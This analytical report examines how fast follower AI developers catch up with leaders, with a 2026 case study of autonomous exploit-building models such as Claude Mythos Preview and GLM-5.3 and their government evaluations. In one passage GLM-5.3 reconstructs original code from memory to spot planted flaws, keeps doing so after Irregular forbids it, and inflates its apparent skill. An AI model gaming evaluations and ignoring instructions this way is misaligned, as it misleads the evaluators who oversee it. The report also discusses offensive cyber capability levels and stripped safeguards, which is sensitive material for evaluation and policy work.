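Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all this and estimates about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author, who co-wrote the 3x estimate, says the new number is subjective and might change from day to day. He also concedes that the 3x method wrongly assumes all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any one time, which could greatly bias the result in either direction.

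A rate between 6x and 16x seems the best guess for a follower with good access to others' models and methods. The 60x figure depends too heavily on a few unusual cases to use for planning.

### How long a follower needs

Suppose the leader used F operations for the first model to reach a dangerous level. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is F/gᵗ. A follower whose compute budget is F/R can meet it once gᵗ = R, so the catch-up time is

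t = ln R / ln g

R is 100 for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute. The table gives the time in years for this and two other ratios.

| Follower's compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A hundredth | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| A thousandth | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

If the follower's own compute grows by a factor s each year, the formula becomes t = ln R / ln(g·s). At g = 3, a follower that starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 2.6 years if it doubles its compute yearly, compared with 4.2 if its compute stays constant. If its spending stays flat but cheaper chips increase its compute 1.3x a year, it needs 3.4 years.

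Because the time depends on the logarithm of R, a leader that used 1,000 times a follower's compute has only three times as long as one that used 10 times the follower's compute.

R compares the follower's training compute with the compute the leader used when it first crossed the threshold, so the leader's later compute doesn't affect it. Suppose the leader's compute grows 5x a year during the 2.6 years the follower needs at g = 6. The leader will then be training with about 6,000 times the follower's compute. The follower will be much further behind the leader than before, but it will have reached the dangerous level.

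The formula makes the delay look more exact than it is. It assumes a steady rate of progress. It also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement at once, which makes the estimated delay too short. In addition, it treats F as the least compute that could have reached the threshold. The first model to cross a threshold may have gone well past it, since developers don't aim training runs at danger thresholds. If a quarter of the compute would have been enough, the follower arrives about nine months sooner than the formula predicts at g = 6.

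### Ways around the training cost

The table assumes that the follower trains its model from scratch, but many developers no longer do this. A developer can download an open-weight "base model", the product of pre-training, and do only the post-training. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 models on a public leaderboard came from just 211 base models. Post-training usually takes much less compute than pre-training. MIRI's author believes it took less than a tenth as much for the vast majority of the models in MIRI's own dataset, although Grok 4's post-training used a great deal.

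Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Teaching models to reason at length before answering improved their results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase would. At g = 6, a tenfold gain saves a follower about 1.3 years. Such gains may come long after the base model's release.

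The second way is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. That figure excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT. A follower that distils a leader's model likewise avoids repeating the leader's training run. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

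Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes it harder to separate a model's danger from its rank. A better model elsewhere doesn't make a dangerous one safer, but it can make the next dangerous one cheaper to build. The leading developer can partly limit this by refusing rivals access or restricting how much they extract, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees from its Claude models. The developer has less control over distillation through thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers. Distillation helps followers catch up but does little to help the leader move ahead, because a distilled model can't take its developer far beyond the model it learned from.

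MIRI's 16x estimate already includes distilled models, so subtracting more time for distillation counts it twice. Starting from the 6x estimate by Ho and colleagues avoids most of this double counting, though developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights, whether released or stolen, avoids the cost of training it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone with suitable hardware could then run a model that had taken a large company's budget to train. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of highly capable closed models. A group with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, so its catch-up time is zero whatever its budget.

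Running costs are also falling, and they are often small to begin with. In research cited by MIRI's author, language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 per success. Cheaper computation has a strong effect on larger jobs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) point out in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a tenfold cut in running costs lets a user run a model ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times more compute to train. They calculate that someone with a fixed budget for running models therefore catches up much faster than someone with a fixed budget for training them.

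The shortest route to a capability determines how far the world lags behind the leader. If ten developers could reach a dangerous level in three years, but one company with nearly the leader's budget gets there in eight months and publishes the weights, everyone has the capability in eight months.

### What slows followers

One reason a follower can fall short of the average rate of progress is that some of the best ideas work only at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested known improvements on small language models and measured how much extra compute each was worth. Three that work at any size were together worth up to 3.5x. Others had no effect at small scale or made the model worse. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was worth 20x to 50x in models large enough to benefit from it.

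Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a companion piece by one of the team, guesses that such scale-dependent ideas account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6.3x at 10^15 operations to 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations would put the total gain from modern methods above 20,000x, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

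If efficiency depends on scale in this way, someone training on a few graphics cards gains less each year than the published rates imply, and the formula above underestimates their catch-up time. This matters much less for a company with a hundredth of a leading developer's compute, because frontier training runs now exceed 10^26 operations, and a hundredth of that is still far above the sizes in these experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used many scale-dependent methods, and its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even if the true number were twice as high, DeepSeek would have had plenty of scale for the most important methods.

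Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for such a company. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that leading developers' methods now spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other people having the same idea.

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress is private. They found that improvements available to everyone cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over 3x a year. Private advantages contributed about as much as shared improvements to the 50-fold fall among major developers at the 15% score. So the old 3x figure may be about right for a follower that has neither the leaders' secrets nor access to their models.

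The private share may be less secret than it looks. Mertens and colleagues count a company's use of "teacher models" as part of its private technology, and some of those teachers could be other companies' models. Microsoft is one of the two most efficient developers in their data, about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Epoch AI uses Microsoft's Phi models as its example of how far synthetic data generated by other models can reduce training compute. A follower can copy that approach without learning anything confidential. The data also leave out reasoning models, so they offer little evidence about the methods that leaders have guarded most closely since 2024.

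Data can hold followers back too. Epoch AI's analysis tentatively attributes most of the measured gain to better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, far more than the differences between the two designs could explain. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks. A follower without that money has to use public data or learn from someone else's model. This probably slows the spread of specialised skills more than general ones, because good examples of specialised work are scarcer.

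### Performance ceilings

When the best model in a field nears a performance ceiling, cheaper training does little to improve it but continues to improve weaker models as quickly as before, so the gap closes. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that this could happen to language models in general. They use a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

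L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute, and 1.7 is the minimum loss, however much compute is used. In the paper's comparison, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000, while a leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve 2.8x. The leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after about 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader by then spends more than 300,000 times as much.

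Evidence from outside the formula is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models in a fixed price range have moved close to the best models overall. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, since such models can go beyond imitating human text. It also may not hold in direct contests, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

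A smaller difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues find that on tasks that need several correct steps in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer the more steps there are. If the leader's model gets each step right 80% of the time and the follower's 60%, the leader is only a third more likely to complete one step, but about four times as likely to complete five (33% against 8%). Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a network, are long chains of steps, so a follower that has almost caught up on an exam may still be far behind the leader on the task that causes the harm.

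## Autonomous exploit building in 2026: the first model to reach it and those that followed

The two steps in an attack on a computer system that matter most here are finding a flaw in some software and writing an exploit for it. AI models were good at finding flaws before 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so much better at writing exploits that the company kept it from the public. By the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it.

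### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers. The company expected other developers to reach the same ability, which would make serious attacks much easier for criminals. It gave the model only to vetted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws first. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the project's dozens of members. It also mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

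The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

Each of those challenges tests one skill. To test whole attacks, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

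AISI then tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that it finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks are easier targets than many real ones because nobody is watching for intruders and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

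### GPT-5.5, the first follower

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer, ranks both models' gains in cyber capability among the largest AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests and was the only model to finish Cooling Tower.

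The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks, with the system-level safeguards switched off. One of them, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives a flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's collection of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, with 70.5% against 65.6%.

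A second developer had roughly caught up on one test within weeks but was still well behind on the other. The six months that CFR mentioned would have predicted neither result well. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, while Anthropic was still restricting its model.

### How large the jump was

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on many tests and its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

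Epoch AI gives two reasons why people disagreed. Some early tests used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were too easy to tell the two models apart. Anthropic also had no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough when it launched the model. It later worked with the researchers who built two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, to test the model on them.

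The case for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose above its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The rise seems to be a direct result of Mythos Preview, but people were also searching far harder than before, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate its model. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

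Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A later model that finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview therefore hasn't necessarily reached a new capability, so followers should be measured by their ability to build exploits.

### GLM-5.2 and the shrinking gap

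Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI released the weights of these models, so the next question was when an open-weight model would match them. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by running an open-weight model on its tests, finding the closed model that performs about as well, and counting the months between their release dates.

In June the leading open-weight model in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) released on 16 June. AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, which is a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude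 Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The followers did worse on the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. AISI doesn't know whether the models stall because they lack a hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long task.

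AISI estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, narrower than in 2025. The narrowing is clear only in the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, the gap is almost seven months, which is within the old range of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an attacker would do. It therefore seems too early to say that followers are catching up faster on whole attacks. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

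An attempt at a simulated network with the full token allowance cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts, which can make up for some lack of skill.

CAISI independently found the same four-month lag, placing GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, whose level of ability had worried Anthropic. AISI warned that its own lag estimates, measured against models up to February, didn't predict whether open-weight developers would repeat April's jumps.

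Some security people thought the focus on waiting for an open-weight Mythos was misplaced. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that GLM-5.2 mattered more because attackers could use it. He expected an underground market to develop around running such models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. His claim that there is now "no stopping attackers" goes too far, but he is right that the models attackers can use matter more. Anthropic had sold a model as capable as GLM-5.2 since February, but in June attackers became able to run one on their own machines, where no company could monitor them or cut them off.

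### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. In Reuters, Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies.

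After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. AISI and Anthropic both found that users could easily bypass or remove the safeguards on the open-weight models they tested.

According to Z.ai, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that both use the same base model, so the whole gain came from post-training. Z.ai said the ability emerged as it expanded the model's trial-and-error training, and that it hadn't set out to make a specialised hacking model. Axios, however, reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. Either way, a follower more than doubled its score in two months without the cost of training a new base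 model.

The 54.4% isn't comparable with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran each task three times and credited the model with every milestone it reached in any run, which can only raise the score. The effect may have been small for GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% in Z.ai's test and 21.4% in CAISI's, but it could be larger for a model whose results vary more from run to run. Z.ai also reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead means little, since Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, because the best models are close to the highest possible score and its rules may count some successes that they shouldn't.

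#### Anthropic's comparison

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which included a direct comparison with Mythos Preview and ran in isolated environments with no live targets. The first test used ExploitBench but counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

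The difference of six successes is too small to show that either model is better. If each model made 410 independent attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much over half the time. But the attempts average ten for each of the 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so a difference this large would arise by chance even more often.

The second test used 100 tasks, picked at random from Anthropic's internal collection, in which a model has to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about one time in sixteen. The result is consistent with GLM-5.3 having an ability its predecessor lacked,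 but the ExploitBench results are much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into a working attack. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. These sessions included no comparison with the same researchers using another model, so they are better evidence of cost than of how far GLM-5.3 had advanced beyond older models.

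Anthropic had an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, because Z.ai is a competitor and the finding makes the decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. Anthropic also helped to measure its own model on ExploitBench. But the result is awkward for Anthropic too, since it puts a rival's free model level with one that Anthropic had described as a leap. Other testers, with different interests, agree on the direction of the result.

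#### Other tests of GLM-5.3

On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it lagged leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the 14 August launch is mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are therefore consistent, although one sounds reassuring and the other alarming. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese product, so it isn't disinterested either, but it would be unlikely to report such a short lag if it wanted to play down a Chinese rival.

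CAISI had also tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, over the summer. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, between GLM-5.2's 21.4% and Mythos Preview's 57.2%. A third government, Japan's, also tested GLM-5.3. Its AI Safety Institute published results on 30 October that rated the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

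The security firm Irregular ran a harder test, CyScenarioBench, which consists of multistage attacks modelled on real incidents. A model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when one fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test with different scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12.

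Irregular's figures also allow a rough comparison with Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI lists as succeeding in 29.2% of all its runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, so it can have succeeded in at most 23% of its runs, even if every run of those three scenarios succeeded. If the two sets of scenarios were about equally hard, GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos Preview at whole attacks, even though it is about level at writing exploits. This fits Z.ai's own assessment that the model was better at finding and checking flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

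In a separate exercise, Irregular found a problem that affects many of these tests. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which made the planted change stand out. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it.

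Remembering a clean copy of a program makes a model look better at finding flaws than it is, because an attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no such copy to remember. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it distorts the lag between open and closed models less than it distorts either score. It matters even less for ExploitBench, where the flaw is already known and the model has to build an exploit for it.

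### Behind the frontier and past the level

By September GLM-5.3 was clearly behind the leading models. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all the scenarios it was given in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which it described as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April.

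The two facts are consistent because the frontier had moved. A developer that is always four months behind the leader still passes every threshold four months after the leader does. Four months after 7 April is 7 August, a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

| Follower | Test | Performs about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Closed models of the time | 6–10 months |
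| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber capabilities | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
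| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, complete exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 months, from the announcement dates |

All of these lags are measured between public dates. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before April, so Z.ai's actual lag behind Anthropic was probably longer. For defenders, the more useful measure is the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a little under five months.

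The lag for GLM-5.3 is also surprisingly short given Epoch AI's result. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the leading developers as a group should have reached its level in about November, but Z.ai reached it in August. Mythos Preview's lead may have been closer to three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, which would make the August date unsurprising. Progress may also have sped up for everyone, or Z.ai may have caught up faster than the trend by learning from the leaders' published results or their models' outputs. The tests can't show which explanation is right because they measure only what GLM-5.3 can do.

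There is good evidence that an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level of exploit building within five months, since Anthropic's and CAISI's tests gave consistent results. The evidence that one has matched it at complete attacks is weaker, and GLM-5.3 probably still falls short there. For a criminal who already knows how to move around a network and lacks only the exploits, exploit building is the ability that matters.

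### What attackers have done with it

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued a few weeks before the end of October that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". He said that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold that worried Anthropic, and that he saw little public evidence that much had changed, though its weights had been public for over a month. He expected more incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He added that the people warning about open weights had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

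Some people gave the name "Black October" to the rush of disclosures of critical flaws that followed, including flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab. Incident responders were overstretched, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier argument but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and he gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability.

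His original argument had a gap that the events of October don't fix. He used a quiet September to judge what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. But defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months by September, so a quiet month then is weak evidence of what a leak with no warning would have done.

October's news is also hard to interpret in the other direction. A rise in disclosed flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders found them, or which model they used. The spike that Epoch AI recorded in April and May came before any comparable open-weight model existed and was probably the work of defenders. Binance's losses may have nothing to do with AI, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build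 one against Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a website that contained it.

There is better evidence that attackers use AI in general. Anthropic reviewed cases of misuse in its own database and found that attackers now use AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and that attacks are becoming more autonomous. A developer can compile this kind of database because it can see how people use its models. No developer can see how people use copies of GLM-5.3 on private machines, so attacks that used it would be hard to recognise even afterwards. Both the lack of confirmed attacks and October's incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 is harmful.

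### The lag in other fields

The four-month lag is for hacking ability, and lags in other areas differ. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of about three months on its general index. CAISI estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.2. Across software, science, mathematics and hacking, it placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

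The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. On the three public mathematics tests, the models were almost level, all scoring 95% or higher. Developers can train for tests they have seen, and strong models all score near the maximum on easy tests, so a lag measured on public benchmarks is likely to be an underestimate.

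Biology has no clear sequence like this one. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so different organisations can give the same flaws to a leader's model and a follower's and compare the results. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon would require novices, a laboratory and a harmless stand-in for the weapon, so developers mostly rely on written questions. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, which leaves no firm date from which to count a follower's lag. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, the model answered more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, so they are not evidence that defenders in biology have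 four months.

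## What a leading developer's caution achieves before others catch up

Frontier-only governance means rules or commitments that apply only to the most advanced models or their developers. In September 2026, such a rule would have covered GPT-6 Astra but missed GLM-5.3, which built exploits about as well as the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Supporters of watching the leaders can accept this gap because they argue that leaders encounter each new danger first and that a few months' notice is worth having.

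Heim and Pilz make the best case that a government can address the most severe risks "at least for a time" by overseeing a handful of companies, since the biggest spenders on compute usually reach dangerous capabilities first. The government can require those companies to test for such capabilities, report worrying results and protect their model weights from theft. It can also learn to step in quickly when one of their models causes harm. Narrow models are again an exception, since one that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host could help someone make a weapon and may not take much compute to train.

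Oversight of the leaders also shows what capabilities followers will soon have. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how long a capability takes to get from the leader to careless or malicious people. They want leaders to share what they find with governments and help build defences before the capability spreads. Where attack is much easier than defence, they want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread, for example by controlling access to compute. Such a restriction has to cover followers, so this argument for overseeing the leaders doesn't support overseeing only the leaders.

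### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval before others catch up an "adaptation buffer". She describes it as a limited time in which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping misusable models away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their worry that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but objects that the policy gets harder to enforce every year. A government with a "frontier target", such as tracking progress towards human-level AI, can watch the largest computing clusters. A government with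 a "fixed-capability target", such as stopping novices from engineering smallpox, has to watch smaller and smaller computers as the capability takes less computing power. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, so that inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes also reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

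The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. She thinks slightly delaying a capability's spread or forecasting it sooner would lengthen the buffer.

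Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Let L be the lag, D the time a defence takes from the decision to the finished protection, and s the time between the leader reaching the capability and defenders starting work. The defence is ready before the capability spreads if

D ≤ L − s

If others reach a capability five months after the leader, a defence that takes four months can start up to a month after the leader gets there, but one that takes two years must start at least 19 months before. The leader's caution after it reaches the capability therefore does almost nothing for slow defences, and only a forecast helps them. Toner's examples for biology include building infrastructure to scale up vaccine production quickly, which is surely a slow defence.

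Toner expects her own strategy to fail if several new threats arrive together within a few years, if the necessary changes are too hard to make, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. The extra training behind GLM-5.3 came close to the last of these, because GLM-5.2's weights were already public.

### What Project Glasswing fixed in time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, provides real numbers for comparing D and L. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, about 143 days later.

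About 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects and got 23,019 candidate flaws. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of those the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical.

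Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the open-source flaws from discovery to repair. Openwall's security mailing list (2026) carried the figures for 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them nearly five months into the project, around the time GLM-5.3's weights were released.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Nearly five months in | 2 November |
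|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the detailed ledger | 629 |

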